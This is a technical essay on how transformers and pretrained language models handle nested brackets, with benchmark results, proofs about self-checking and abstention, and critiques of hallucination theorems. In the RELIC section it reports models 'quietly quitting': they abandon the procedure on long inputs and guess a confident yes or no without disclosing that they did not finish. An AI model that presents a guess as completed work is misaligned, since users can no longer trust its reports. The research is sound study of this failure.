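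The start token matters because a plain average is the same for `(` and `((`, since every symbol in both is an opening bracket. Adding a start token makes the proportion of opening brackets differ between the two. In the model that had one, at least one head usually pointed from each closing bracket to the last bracket still open, as a stack would. But Ebrahimi and colleagues also found that the model without a start token almost never showed this pattern on Dyck-2, even at training lengths, where it was nearly perfect, so it must have been using some other method.

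Wen and colleagues showed that such alternatives are common. They studied two-layer models whose first layer passes on only each bracket's type and depth. Such a model can predict Dyck strings of bounded depth at any length only if the contributions of a matched pair to the second layer's attention cancel out. After `[()()()`, for example, the only valid closing bracket is `]`, and this holds for any number of round pairs. If each pair left a small remainder, enough pairs would together outweigh the square bracket's contribution.

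Many attention patterns meet this condition, including uniform attention, which gives every position the same weight, so nobody could tell from it which brackets match. The proof assumes that the small constant ε in layer normalisation is zero, but attention patterns also varied among trained models. Wen and colleagues trained two-layer models on Dyck-2 strings of depth up to 4 and fewer than 28 symbols. All of them predicted the right closing bracket at least 97% of the time. Across 40 random starts, however, stack-like patterns were uncommon, and the models' attention patterns on the same string differed by an average of 2.20 with position encoding and 2.27 without, on a measure where random patterns differ by 2.85.

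Someone inspecting attention maps could therefore easily misjudge which algorithm a model uses and how it will behave on longer strings. Wen and colleagues tested models on strings of 400 to 500 symbols and found that models that cancelled matched pairs less well tended to do worse. They then penalised models during training whenever a block of matched brackets at the start of a string changed later predictions. The penalised models had the same architecture but cancelled matched pairs better and were more accurate on the long strings.

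## How pretrained language models handle nested structure

Chatbots and coding assistants run on pretrained models, which learn about brackets mainly from ordinary code and text. When such a model does worse on longer or more deeply nested inputs, there are at least three possible causes. It may have reached the limit of what it can compute in a single pass, it may not have learned a reliable method in training, or it may have made mistakes in the steps it wrote out.

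These causes should leave different evidence. A single-pass limit applies only to answers given without written steps. A training failure can disappear when the same architecture is trained differently. Mistakes in written steps accumulate, so accuracy should fall roughly exponentially as the number of steps grows.

### Closing up to four parentheses

Some pretrained models fail on inputs far too short for the theorems to matter. Rai and colleagues asked seven models released between 2019 and 2023 to complete lines of Python such as `print(str(str(454`, which needs three closing parentheses. All seven have a single token for each run of one to four closing parentheses, so each model only had to choose the right token in a single pass. For each count of parentheses, the 150 test prompts differed only in the three-digit number. The table shows the percentage each model got right.

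| Model | One | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 100 | 100 | 49 | 0 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 100 | 100 | 93 | 0 |
| GPT-2 Large | 100 | 100 | 88 | 0 |
| GPT-2 XL | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama2-7b | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| CodeLlama-7b | 99 | 100 | 98 | 87 |
| Pythia-6.9b | 100 | 100 | 100 | 83 |

Limited expressivity is unlikely to explain the errors. The C-RASP program that counts to depth 4 needs only two transformer layers, and even GPT-2 Small has 12. Lack of size does not explain them either, since GPT-2 XL got every three-parenthesis prompt wrong while GPT-2 Medium, about a quarter as large, got 93% right.

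### Reliable and unreliable components

Rai and colleagues traced the errors to competition between components inside each model. Every attention head and feed-forward neuron adds a vector to the total that determines the next token. The researchers converted each vector into scores for the four closing tokens to see which token's score each component raised the most.

Most components were useful for only one number of parentheses. Of CodeLlama's 1,024 heads, 27 favoured the right token at least 70% of the time for exactly one number, six did so for two, and one did so for all four. That last head was right almost every time, while the whole model averaged 96%. The head attended mainly to the first function name whose parenthesis was still open.

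Neurons are less flexible than heads. A neuron adds the same vector each time, multiplied by a number that depends on the input and may be negative. One CodeLlama neuron typically has a negative multiplier when the line needs one closing parenthesis, which raises the score of `)`. When the line needs four, the multiplier is usually positive, which raises the score of `))))` but also of `)))`. No component in any of the models reliably favoured a token only when it was correct. The model's choice depends on the sum of many imprecise contributions, and it is wrong when the unreliable ones outweigh the reliable ones.

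To test this explanation, Rai and colleagues multiplied the output of the most reliable heads by a constant between 1.1 and 2, without retraining the models. Boosting ten heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy from 0% to about 100% on both three and four parentheses. With up to 60 boosted heads, every model reached about 100% on every number of parentheses, except GPT-2 Small on four. Boosting 20 heads did little harm to general coding. On HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, CodeLlama's score fell from 30.5% to 29.9% and Llama2's rose from 11.6% to 17.1%.

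These models therefore already had most of what they needed to answer correctly, but training had not given their reliable heads enough influence over the output. It is less certain how far this applies to real code, because Rai and colleagues chose the heads using prompts from the same template as the test prompts. They also caution that synthetic data may have exaggerated the benefit.

### Checking long strings with written reasoning

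In tests published in September 2026, Laber and colleagues used longer strings and let the models reason in text. They tested five models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, all trained to imitate the larger reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Each had to classify strings of 2 to 500 brackets, of three types, as correctly nested or not. Each length had 100 strings. About half were correct, and the rest were correct strings with one bracket deleted. A model could write up to 75,000 tokens, and an unfinished answer counted as wrong.

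Laber and colleagues described the decline in accuracy with the formula

accuracy at length n = floor + (start − floor) × e^(−n/ν),

where the floor is the accuracy on very long strings and the start is the accuracy at length zero. The decay length ν is the number of brackets over which accuracy falls about 63% of the way from the start to the floor. A model with a larger ν copes with longer strings.

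Laber and colleagues fitted the formula once with the same floor for all five models and once with a separate floor for each. How much ν grows with model size differs between the two fits. The table gives the decay lengths from both at the recommended temperature, which controls how random a model's output is.

| Task and fit | 1.5B | 7B | 14B | 32B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets, shared floor | 32 | 62 | 390 | 302 | 362 |
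| Brackets, separate floors | 27 | 42 | 39 | 45 | 34 |
| Addition, shared floor | 26 | 67 | 131 | 212 | 363 |

For brackets, separate floors predict held-out results much better than a shared floor does (−187 against −319, where higher is better). The larger models levelled off near 50%, the level expected from guessing, while the smaller ones fell to nearly zero because they often gave no answer. A shared floor cannot represent both patterns, and it probably fits the larger models' guessing as a slow decline.

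With separate floors, doubling the number of parameters multiplies ν by only about 1.05, and the estimate is compatible with no growth. At the two other temperatures tested, the factor is about 1.2. With a shared floor, it is 1.6, the same as for addition. Separate floors fit better, which suggests that the larger models were more likely to finish with an answer but could check only slightly longer strings, if at all. A model with ν = 40 that starts at 100% accuracy and has a floor of 50% is right 68% of the time on strings of 40 brackets and 54% on strings of 100.

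Independent mistakes would produce an exponential decline. If a model mishandles each bracket with probability p and has to guess after a mistake, its chance of getting through n brackets without a mistake is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−pn). A decay length of 40 brackets would mean a mistake on about 2.5% of brackets. However, the curve would look the same if the model had a 2.5% chance at each bracket of switching to guessing.

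In correct answers, the length of the reasoning grew roughly as n^0.6, where n is the length of the string, so doubling the string increased the output by only about half. The models wrote less per bracket as strings got longer, although some of the correct answers on long strings must have been lucky guesses. For the largest model, the fitted values imply about 52 tokens per bracket at 120 brackets and 29 at 500.

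The models also seem to have missed a shortcut in the test. Deleting one bracket leaves an odd number of symbols, so a program could classify every string by checking whether its length is even. Almost all of the larger models' answers included the word "stack", which suggests they were trying to follow the standard method.

### Carrying out a given procedure

In *Exploration of Fast-Slow Latent Recurrence for Train-Short, Test-Long Generalization*, Takashiro, Koyama and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5 and other commercial models on strings with 30 bracket types and a maximum depth of 5. After each symbol, the model had to give the closing bracket for the innermost open bracket, or a star if no bracket was open. For `([])`, the correct output is `)])*`. The prompt forbade code tools and included the whole stack algorithm, so the model did not have to find a method itself.

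Accuracy still fell rapidly with length. The models' internal reasoning also used so much of the output allowance that the test was reliable only up to about 1,000 symbols. In one published excerpt, Claude Opus 4.5 recopied much of the input to count its length. It then wrote lines such as "Stack: [previous stack state]", with a placeholder where the brackets should have been. The excerpt may be a summary of the model's reasoning rather than the full text, so it is weak evidence of what went wrong.

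Takashiro and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base, an open-weight transformer with 4 billion parameters, on strings of at most 40 symbols. The fine-tuned model stayed accurate on longer strings than the commercial models did, and fell to the chance rate of about 50% only at 20,480 symbols. Chance is this high because the answer after an opening bracket is its partner, which a model can give without remembering earlier symbols.

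This comparison favours the training explanation. If the commercial models are also transformers, the architecture does not explain why they failed at such short lengths. Yao and colleagues' constructions also show that transformers can handle strings of any length nested to depth 5. But architecture probably affects how well the training carries over to longer strings. After training on the same short strings, a small recurrent model that updated its memory several times after each symbol kept about 80% accuracy up to 100,000 symbols.

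Dong, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy*, tested twelve models from 2024 and 2025 on a wider range of procedures. The Chomsky hierarchy ranks languages by the kind of machine needed to recognise them. Context-sensitive languages rank above regular and context-free ones and need a memory that grows in proportion to the input. Recursively enumerable languages are at the top and need a Turing machine. The context-free tasks form two groups. In the deterministic group, which includes Dyck languages, the machine never has to choose between possible moves.

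In one of the 115 tasks, the model had to simulate a machine on the string "abba" and report the number of steps, the final state and two counts of marked symbols. An answer counted as correct only if every part was right. The table gives the percentage of tasks answered correctly by each of four of the models.

| Model | Regular | Context-free, deterministic | Context-free, nondeterministic | Context-sensitive | Recursively enumerable |
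|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 33 | 21 | 29 | 25 | 22 |
| GPT-5 | 25 | 7 | 19 | 21 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33 | 21 | 24 | 7 | 13 |
| Qwen3-235B | 42 | 21 | 19 | 14 | 13 |

Dong and colleagues report that o3, the best model overall, got 27.8% of tasks fully right, though its scores on the five groups average about 26%. It got 56% of the individual parts right, so many of its answers were partly correct.

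Dong and colleagues' figures do not support their conclusion that performance falls steadily up the hierarchy. Both o3 and GPT-5 did worst on deterministic context-free tasks, which are near the bottom. The groups are also small, and GPT-5's 7% is two correct answers out of 29. Longer inputs lowered accuracy across the models, which suggests that the number of steps matters at least as much as the type of machine.

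Dong and colleagues also argue that the models know the rules but fail to carry them out. They had a language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, grade the failed answers of seven models from 1 to 5. Average grades ranged from 3.7 to 4.4 for interpreting the machine's terms and from 3.0 to 4.0 for applying its rules. All seven models scored lower on applying the rules, though for some the gap was small. The grades come from a single judge, which also graded its own answers.

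Repeated attempts give better evidence that errors come more from unreliable execution than from ignorance of the rules. On deterministic context-free tasks, DeepSeek-V3.1 was right in 18% of single attempts, but at least one of 32 attempts was right on 46% of the tasks. It could therefore sometimes complete a procedure that it usually got wrong. However, some of these successes may have been luck, and all 32 attempts failed on the other 54% of tasks. Taking the most common answer raised accuracy only to 23%.

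### Switching from rules to guesses

A model may also stop following the procedure. In *RELIC* (July 2026), Petty, Hu and colleagues gave eight models a context-free grammar and a string, and asked whether the grammar generates the string. For example, the rules S → A B, A → x and B → y generate "x y" but not "y x". The 200 test grammars were random, with up to 500 rules for combining symbols, and the strings had up to 50 symbols.

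The OpenAI models were tested between 14 April and 1 May 2025. o3 did best, scoring 70.4%, where guessing gives 50%. GPT-4.1 mini scored 63.4%, o4-mini scored 59.2%, and the other five models scored between 48% and 54%. Accuracy dropped quickly with length, mostly between 5 and 15 symbols, and every model fell to about chance on the largest grammars.

The amount the models wrote helps explain why. The number of tokens peaked on short strings, at about a tenth of each model's limit, and then fell. A model that followed a standard parsing method with occasional mistakes would write much more on longer strings. These methods take a number of steps proportional to the size of the grammar times the cube of the string's length, so doubling the string multiplies the work by eight.

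Petty and colleagues used GPT-5 to sort the written reasoning of the three GPT-4.1 models into attempts to apply the rules and guesses based on superficial features. The share of rule-based attempts and the token counts began to fall at about the same string lengths. In one case, a model correctly rejected a string, but its stated reason was that the string lacked a symbol that the grammar did not contain.

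This is the clearest evidence that giving up, as well as accumulated error, causes the decline. OpenAI hides the full reasoning of o3 and o4-mini, so the evidence for them is less direct, but their token counts followed the same pattern. Petty and colleagues call the behaviour "quiet quitting", because a user who sees only the final yes or no cannot tell that the model guessed. They also found answers where a model chose a valid method but misapplied it. Such mistakes may be common, since GPT-5 classified the general approach and not the correctness of each step.

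Petty and colleagues suggest that the best models could have succeeded with better strategies. That is plausible for short strings and small grammars, where some models did apply the rules successfully. For 500 rules and 50 symbols, however, the formula gives a worst case of 62.5 million steps, far more than a model could write. A good parser can often skip much of this work, but stopping early may be reasonable on inputs of this size. The models' mistake was to answer as if they had finished. The prompt encouraged this by requiring every response to end in yes or no, which left no clear way to abstain.

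Fine-tuning two small Gemma models on grammars and strings with the correct answers did not significantly improve their performance, so the failures probably did not come from misunderstanding the question. But the training examples contained no worked derivations, and labels for intermediate steps seem to have been decisive in Altabaa and colleagues' experiment with network links.

Neither Laber and colleagues' results nor the RELIC results isolate the error rate of individual steps. The rotation task from He and colleagues came closer, because Qwen3-32B's accuracy on short inputs matched what a roughly constant error rate per lookup would produce.

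### Newer models and code tools

Newer models have since overtaken all the models that produced these scores. Claude Opus 4.5 is the most recent model named here, and the RELIC scores for o3 date from spring 2025. The results show how pretrained models can fail on nested structure, but they do not set an upper limit on what the leading models of December 2026 can do.

They also measure how well models carry out procedures without running code. In Dong and colleagues' comparison, ordinary programs solved every task correctly in less than a millisecond, while o3 took an average of 26 seconds on each deterministic context-free task. The stack algorithm for checking brackets is a few lines long, and a model that can write and run it does not have to track the brackets itself. A coding agent's success with brackets then depends mainly on whether it runs such a check and acts on the result.

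## Whether a model can detect inputs beyond its own limit

A coding agent that runs a bracket checker can rely on the result. A model without a checker has to judge from the input whether its own answer will be right, and the proven limits on its answers also apply to that judgement. If a yes/no task is beyond a class of models, no model in the class can flag all of its wrong answers and none of its right ones. It may still be able to abstain on every input of some recognisable kind, which is much easier.

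### Flipping the flagged answers

Transformers with hard attention cannot compute parity. Suppose one of them answers parity questions anyway, and another, the detector, flags exactly the strings that the first gets wrong. If the first model calls 10110 even, for example, the detector flags it. Parity has only two answers, so reversing each flagged answer corrects it. Together the two models would compute parity on every string, which no hard-attention transformer can do, so the detector cannot exist. The same argument applies to any yes/no task that a class of models cannot solve, and to a detector that is part of the model it checks.

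This argument is derived from the definitions rather than taken from a published paper. It assumes that the class also contains a combined model, which runs the original model and the detector side by side and reverses the original model's answer whenever the detector flags the input. Hard-attention transformers meet this condition because the combined model needs only the total width and attention heads of the two models, plus a small network to reverse the answer. AC0, TC0 and C-RASP also meet it.

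Combining a model of a fixed size with a detector gives a model larger than either, so a limit on models of that size does not apply to the combination. For one-layer transformers checking brackets, the proof by Bhattamishra and colleagues still limits the combination. Alice and Bob, the two parties in the proof, can run the model and then the detector, so the model's width times heads plus the detector's must be at least what a single model needs to solve the task. At 16 bits of precision and 100,000 symbols, that total is about 1,020. A model and a detector with 300 each therefore cannot solve the task together, but the same model with a larger detector might.

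The argument doesn't apply to a detector outside the class either. A model that answers in a single pass and then writes out its steps can compute more the second time, so it could in principle catch every error in its first answer.

When a question has more than two possible answers, flagging one as wrong rules out only that answer, so the argument requires a checker that can judge any proposed answer. Running this checker on all the candidates at once and keeping the one it accepts would solve the task. The rotation task of He and colleagues has 60 possible answers, so 60 copies of the checker would be enough. Therefore, if TC0 and NC1 differ, a single pass cannot reliably check a bare final orientation on inputs of every length.

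When answers are long, though, there are too many candidates to try. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, give the example of a path through a network. A TC0 circuit can check a proposed path by looking up all its links in parallel. Deciding whether any path exists is among the hardest problems in NL, a class that TC0 probably does not contain. So in a single pass, a model can check paths that it probably could not find.

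### Abstaining by depth

A model can avoid wrong answers by recognising a set of inputs on which it is always right and declining the rest. It does not need to identify which of the declined inputs it would have got wrong. For example, a model that reliably handles several bracket types up to depth 4 can ignore the types, track the depth with the counting program described earlier, and decline any string that goes deeper than 4.

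| String | Greatest depth | Correctly nested | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| `([()[]])` | 3 | yes | "correct" |
| `([)]` | 2 | no | "incorrect" |
| `((((()))))` | 5 | yes | declines |
| `(((([)))))` | 5 | no | declines |

The model gives the same response to the last two strings, so nobody can recover the right answers by flipping.

Transformers with hard attention can apply this rule. Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2023), in *Logical Languages Accepted by Transformer Encoders with Hard Attention*, proved that such transformers can recognise every regular language in AC0. The strings whose depth stays between 0 and 4 form such a language, and so do the correctly nested strings among them. The model can therefore recognise whether an input is within its limit, even though it cannot recognise Dyck-2 without a depth limit. Softmax transformers with fixed precision and only global heads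 cannot apply the rule, because they cannot track depth even up to 1.

How much abstaining reduces coverage depends on which strings the model receives. In a random correctly nested string of n pairs, the greatest depth averages about √(πn) − 3/2 when n is large, or roughly 19 at n = 128. With one bracket type, exactly (3^(n−1) + 1)/2 of these strings stay within depth 4. Dividing this count by the number of correctly nested strings of that length gives the coverage, which is the same for any number of bracket types.

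| Pairs | Average greatest depth | Share of strings the model answers |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 77% |
| 16 | 6 | 20% |
| 32 | 9 | 0.6% |
| 64 | 13 | about 1.6 in a million |
| 128 | 19 | about 4 in 100 trillion |

Ordinary prose is much shallower, and by Karlsson's counts, a limit of 4 would exclude almost none of it. Code needs a higher limit. *Roughly Polynomial Time* (2016) likewise notes that how often an algorithm returns "don't know" depends on which set of inputs is counted.

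The rule is safe only if the model is reliable up to the limit. Trained models also fail on long, shallow strings, so a practical rule would probably have to limit length as well. Someone also has to find the limits for each particular model.

### Why parity is different

Parity has no property like nesting depth that makes some strings easier than others of the same length, because flipping any bit of any string changes the answer. A hard-attention model could memorise the answers up to some length and decline to answer for longer strings, but there is little else it can safely do.

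This follows from a known bound on how well AC0 circuits agree with parity. Suppose a hard-attention model answers on a share p of all n-bit strings and is right whenever it answers. If we replace its abstentions with a fixed guess, either always "odd" or always "even", one of the two guesses is right on at least half of those strings. With that guess, the new model is right on at least p + (1 − p)/2 of all strings and wrong on at most (1 − p)/2, a difference of at least p.

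Complexity theorists call this difference the correlation with parity. Impagliazzo, Matthews and Paturi (2011), in *A Satisfiability Algorithm for AC0*, proved that for a circuit with cn gates and d layers it is at most

2^(−n / O(log c + d log d)^(d−1)).

Hao and colleagues showed that hard-attention transformers recognise only languages in AC0, so the bound also limits p. As strings get longer, a model that never answers wrongly must therefore abstain on almost all of them. The O notation hides a constant, so the formula doesn't give a figure for a particular length, and it may be too loose to be useful for short strings if the model has many layers.

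Impagliazzo and colleagues also describe a construction that comes close to the bound. It splits the string into an odd number of groups and outputs 1 only if every group has an odd number of ones, which means the whole string does too. A model could answer "odd" in that case and abstain otherwise. With 99 bits in 11 groups of 9, it would answer for one string in 2,048 (2^11). With 999 bits in 111 groups of 9, it would answer for one in about 2.6 × 10^33.

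The same bound strengthens the flipping argument. Reversing the model's answers wherever the detector flags an error gives a new model that is right exactly when the detector is right. This new model is also in AC0, so it agrees with parity on barely more than half of long random strings. On those strings, a hard-attention detector of parity errors is therefore barely more accurate than random guessing.

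Some stronger circuits have the same difficulty. *Tight Correlation Bounds for Circuits Between AC0 and TC0* (2023) extends the bound to circuits with certain gates more powerful than AND and OR. *A Duality Between Depth-Three Formulas and Approximation by Depth-Two* (2017) covers AC0 circuits with extra gates that count modulo an odd prime, such as 3. It shows that if such a circuit never outputs "odd" wrongly, it can output "odd" on only a tiny share of strings. By symmetry the same is true of "even", so such a circuit must abstain on almost all strings if it is never wrong. The known bounds are much weaker for circuits that may err in both directions.

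None of this applies to softmax attention with enough precision. Chiang and Cholak's transformer computes parity correctly at every input length, so it has no errors to detect.

### Algorithms that never guess

Complexity theorists have studied this kind of abstention for decades. *Average-Case Complexity* (Bogdanov and Trevisan, 2006) defines an errorless heuristic algorithm as one that always outputs either the right answer or a failure symbol, and that outputs the failure symbol on at most a fraction δ of inputs. An ordinary heuristic algorithm may give wrong answers on up to a fraction δ of inputs.

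The two standards differ most when one answer is rare. If only one input in a million has the answer "yes", an algorithm that always outputs "no" is rarely wrong but not errorless. The parity model that declines to answer nearly every input is errorless, though its δ is close to 1.

An algorithm that is always right when it finishes can be made errorless under a time limit by having it output the failure symbol if time runs out. Bogdanov and Trevisan prove that a task has an algorithm that is fast on average, in a precise sense, exactly when it has errorless algorithms whose running time grows polynomially with n and 1/δ. A model that followed the stack procedure without mistakes could treat its token budget as the time limit and report that it had not finished. On long inputs, the models that Petty and colleagues tested instead stopped early without reporting that they had not finished.

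A user can run a randomised algorithm many times to decide when to abstain, provided that no input makes it give a wrong answer in more than a quarter of its runs. The user abstains if more than a third of the runs fail to return an answer, and otherwise takes the majority answer. The chance of a wrong result falls exponentially with the number of runs. Language models have no such guaranteed bound on how often they are wrong. On an input beyond its limit, a model may give the same wrong answer nearly every time, and repetition would only make that answer look more certain.

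### Learners that know what they know

Learning theory has a similar standard for a learner that is still working out the rule. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) introduced a framework in which an adversary picks the inputs one at a time. The learner must either answer each one accurately or say "I don't know". When it says "I don't know", it is told the answer, but it may do this only a limited number of times.

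A learner can keep a list of every rule that fits the answers so far. If all the rules agree on the next input, it gives that answer, and otherwise it abstains. Each abstention removes at least one rule, so a learner that starts with |H| possible rules abstains at most |H| − 1 times.

A learner that must never be wrong may have to abstain very often. Suppose that exactly one n-bit string has the label "yes". A learner allowed one mistake can say "no" until it is wrong, and then it knows the answer, but a learner allowed none has to abstain on every new string until it sees the right one, up to 2^n − 1 times. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum proved in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* that, for any finite set H of possible rules, a learner allowed k mistakes needs at most (k + 1)|H|^(1/(k+1)) abstentions. With a million possible rules, this bound is 2,000 abstentions if one mistake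 is allowed and 300 if two are, compared with up to 999,999 if none are.

The guarantee of accuracy assumes that the true rule is on the learner's list, and a task beyond a model's expressivity breaks this assumption. If all of a learner's rules counted each type of bracket separately, they would all agree that `([)]` is correct, and the learner would give the wrong answer without signaling any doubt. It could discover the problem only from feedback. Li and colleagues note that once the known answers had eliminated every rule, the learner could conclude that the true rule was never on its list.

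### Does limited running time prevent checking?

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations On Some Basic Limitations of Transformer-Based Language Models*, argue that language models cannot check work that takes longer than their own running time. For an input of N tokens represented by vectors of d numbers, they put that time at about N²·d operations, regardless of the task. On their system, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct performs about 109 billion operations on any prompt of 17 tokens. According to their theorem, if a prompt contains a task that takes n³ steps or more, the model will unavoidably hallucinate, meaning it will produce false or unfounded output.

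The theorem concerns growth, so it doesn't settle what happens with a particular prompt. With vectors of 4,000 numbers and a prompt of 1,000 tokens, N²·d is 4 billion, while n³ is less than 1 billion. The theorem also treats the number of steps a known method takes as the number the task requires. The textbook method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ steps, but faster methods exist.

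Written steps weaken the argument further, because N²·d is the amount of computation needed to produce only one token. The results on chain of thought showed that, with enough tokens, an idealised transformer can solve even tasks that need n³ steps. Sikka and Sikka doubt that reasoning tokens help because each comes from the same limited operation, but many small operations can add up to a long computation, as they do in any computer. Their other objection, that real token limits are far too low for many tasks, is sound.

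Their claim about checking rests on the travelling salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. They say that an agent would have to compare a route through 20 cities with about 10^17 others to confirm that it is the shortest. They conclude from such cases that checking is often harder than solving. That cannot be right here, because anyone who can find the shortest route can check a proposed one by comparing the lengths. Dynamic programming, a standard exact method, finds the shortest route through 20 cities in only about 400 million steps. Checking only that a route is shorter than a given length takes one addition per city.

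A narrower version of the claim holds. If a yes/no task is beyond a class of models and the answer comes without working, the flipping argument shows that no checker in that class is always right. A checker can do better if the answer includes working that it can verify line by line.

Tools remove the limit on running time, because a program the model starts can run for longer than the model does. Sikka and Sikka accept that composite systems may help, and that several models together can do more than a single model can. But by their count, a fixed number of models increases the number of available steps only by a constant factor.

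The proof shows that a model with too little time cannot solve every instance of the task, but it doesn't show that the model must give a false answer, since the model could decline to answer. The size of a task is often easy to read from the prompt. For instance, a model could count the cities in a route-planning problem and decline if there are more than ten, without working out any routes.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

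Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, make a more general claim that does not depend on running time. They represent the truth as a function f that gives exactly one correct output for every input, and define hallucination as any mismatch between a model and f. They then list all the models in question and all possible inputs, and construct f to disagree with each model somewhere:

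| | Input 0 | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **yes** | no | no |
| Model 1 | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model 2 | no | no | **no** |
| Truth f | no | no | yes |

For every i, the correct answer on input i differs from model i's answer, so every model on the list is wrong at least once. A variant of this diagonal construction makes each model wrong on infinitely many inputs.

The proof is correct, but it defines f, the function that gives the correct answers, so that the models fail. For any model there is some f on which it fails, and that f need not be a question anyone would ask. The theorem covers every computable function that always gives an output, including an ordinary bracket checker, which "hallucinates" relative to some invented f even though it is never wrong about brackets.

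The theorem still applies to a model that writes out its steps, since such a model is a computable function. Xu and colleagues conclude that no model can eliminate its own hallucinations by reasoning in text. They say the theorem doesn't apply to models with external tools or knowledge, which can supply information about f beyond the training examples. That depends on the tool, because a model with a fixed, computable tool is still a computable function, and the same construction gives some other f on which the pair fails. Such a tool helps because it suits the question the user actually asked.

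The definition also counts "I don't know" as a hallucination whenever f gives a definite answer, but Xu and colleagues say in their discussion that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They add that once it answers any question outside its training data, it will be wrong in some formal world. Only the actual world matters for abstention. The model that declines deep strings answers many strings it has never seen, and all its answers about brackets are right.

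Xu and colleagues also list tasks that are too hard for models with limited time. One is to write out every string of length n over two characters. For n = 50 there are about 10^15 strings, so no model could finish, but a model needs only the value of n to recognise this. Other tasks, such as deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula, are harder to judge. Some large formulas are easy, so a model that declined all large formulas would be safe but would turn down some it could solve.

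Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, restate the theorem and add the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will ever stop. Their proof requires the model to answer yes or no. No algorithm can do this correctly for all programs, so the model will be wrong infinitely often. If "I don't know" is also allowed, an algorithm can avoid errors even on this problem by running the program for a million steps, then answering "yes" if it has stopped and "I don't know" otherwise.

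## Whether the point of failure can be calculated in advance

A developer can test a model to find the depth or length beyond which it should abstain, but tests cover only a finite number of inputs. The developer could instead try to calculate the limit from the length of the training examples or from the model's weights. A model with access to its own weights could attempt the same calculation. Several theorems show that no method works for all transformers, and that for some restricted kinds a method exists but may take far too long.

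### How long the training strings must be

As with Huang and colleagues' idealised learner, training on long enough strings rules out every wrong program. Only finitely many C-RASP programs fit within a given size, so there is a length by which any two that define different languages give different results on at least one string. A program within that size that fits all the training strings up to that length is correct at every length.

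However, Yang and colleagues proved in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* that no algorithm can calculate this length, or even an upper limit on it, from the size of the programs. This holds even for programs with only two layers.

The proof relies on Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks for a general method of deciding whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. The mathematician Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof in 1970 that no such method exists. Yang and colleagues turn any equation of this kind into a C-RASP program in four steps:

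1. They break the equation into small ones of the forms x = c, x + y = z and x · y = z. For example, x · y + 3 = w becomes x · y = z, u = 3 and z + u = w.
2. They represent each number by how often a letter occurs. The string `xxyyyzzzzz` stands for x = 2, y = 3 and z = 5, and a program checks that x + y = z by comparing counts.
3. C-RASP can add counts but not multiply them, so they write a product as repeated addition. For 2 · 3 = 6, the string is `xx zzyZZY zzyZZY zzyZZY`, with spaces added here for legibility. At each `y`, the program checks that the z's so far exceed the Z's by the number of x's. At each `Y`, it checks that the z's and Z's are equal. Every block must then contain as many z's as there are x's, so the total number of z's is the product.
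4. They join the strings for all the small equations with a separator, and require each variable to have the same count wherever it appears.

The finished program accepts only strings that spell out a solution, so it accepts at least one string exactly when the equation has a solution. Therefore, no algorithm can tell, for every C-RASP program, whether the program accepts at least one string. A formula for the training length would provide such an algorithm. One could calculate the length, run the program on every string up to that length, and, if it rejected them all, conclude that it accepts no strings.

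The result also holds for transformers that round their numbers to a fixed precision everywhere except inside attention, because these transformers recognise the same languages as C-RASP.

The argument can be extended, though the paper does not do so, to a developer who has the weights. A program could judge bracket strings correctly but also accept any string of letters that spells out a solution to a given equation. A correct bracket checker rejects all strings of letters, so this program makes an error exactly when the equation has a solution. An algorithm that could find the shortest error of any program, or report that there was none, would therefore solve Hilbert's tenth problem, which no algorithm can do. A model that reads its own weights and reasons in text is also running an algorithm, so it faces the same limit.

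If an error exists, trying every string in order of length will eventually find it, but there is no way to tell in general when the search can stop. The answer may still be easy to find for a particular program. For example, the counting program for depth 4 has a short proof of correctness.

### Fixed precision brings back a bound

Real hardware also rounds inside attention. For transformers with this rounding, Yang and colleagues proved that a computable training length exists, but that it can grow exponentially with the model's precision, width and number of layers. For example, a one-layer transformer with p bits of precision can recognise the strings that contain at least 2^p a's. With 16 bits, it rejects every string shorter than 65,536 symbols, so those strings can't distinguish it from a model that rejects every string of any length.

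This bound is of little use for brackets because it covers transformers with only global heads and no position vectors, which Li and Cotterell showed cannot recognise nesting even at depth 1. There is no general bound for C-RASP programs, which can recognise nesting.

Two papers from the autumn of 2026 refine the fixed-precision result. An exponential length implies a doubly exponential number of training strings, because the number of possible strings grows exponentially with length. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reduces this to a single exponential by abbreviating repetition, so that a million a's becomes "a, 1,000,000 times". Any two different programs without subtraction disagree on some string whose abbreviated form is short, so a learner needs only strings of that kind. The same holds for programs with subtraction if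 they have a single layer of counting.

Zetzsche and colleagues' result may explain why transformers fail at parity even when the number of ones is limited. If a string may contain at most 2k ones, a C-RASP program can decide whether their number is even, so Huang and colleagues' account predicts that transformers will succeed on longer inputs. In experiments, they fail even when the limit is about 50. Zetzsche and colleagues point out that the program has to list every even number up to 2k, so their bound on the number of training examples grows exponentially with k. A program that checks for more than k ones only has to include the number k, which takes about log k digits. The bound for this task grows polynomially, and transformers learn it almost perfectly. Because these are upper bounds, they are consistent with the failures on parity but don't prove that training needs so many examples.

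Zetzsche and colleagues also mention a language that is outside both of their classes but still has a small bound. It is equivalent to brackets of one type nested to depth 1, so the lack of a general bound for C-RASP doesn't rule out a small bound for a particular nested language.

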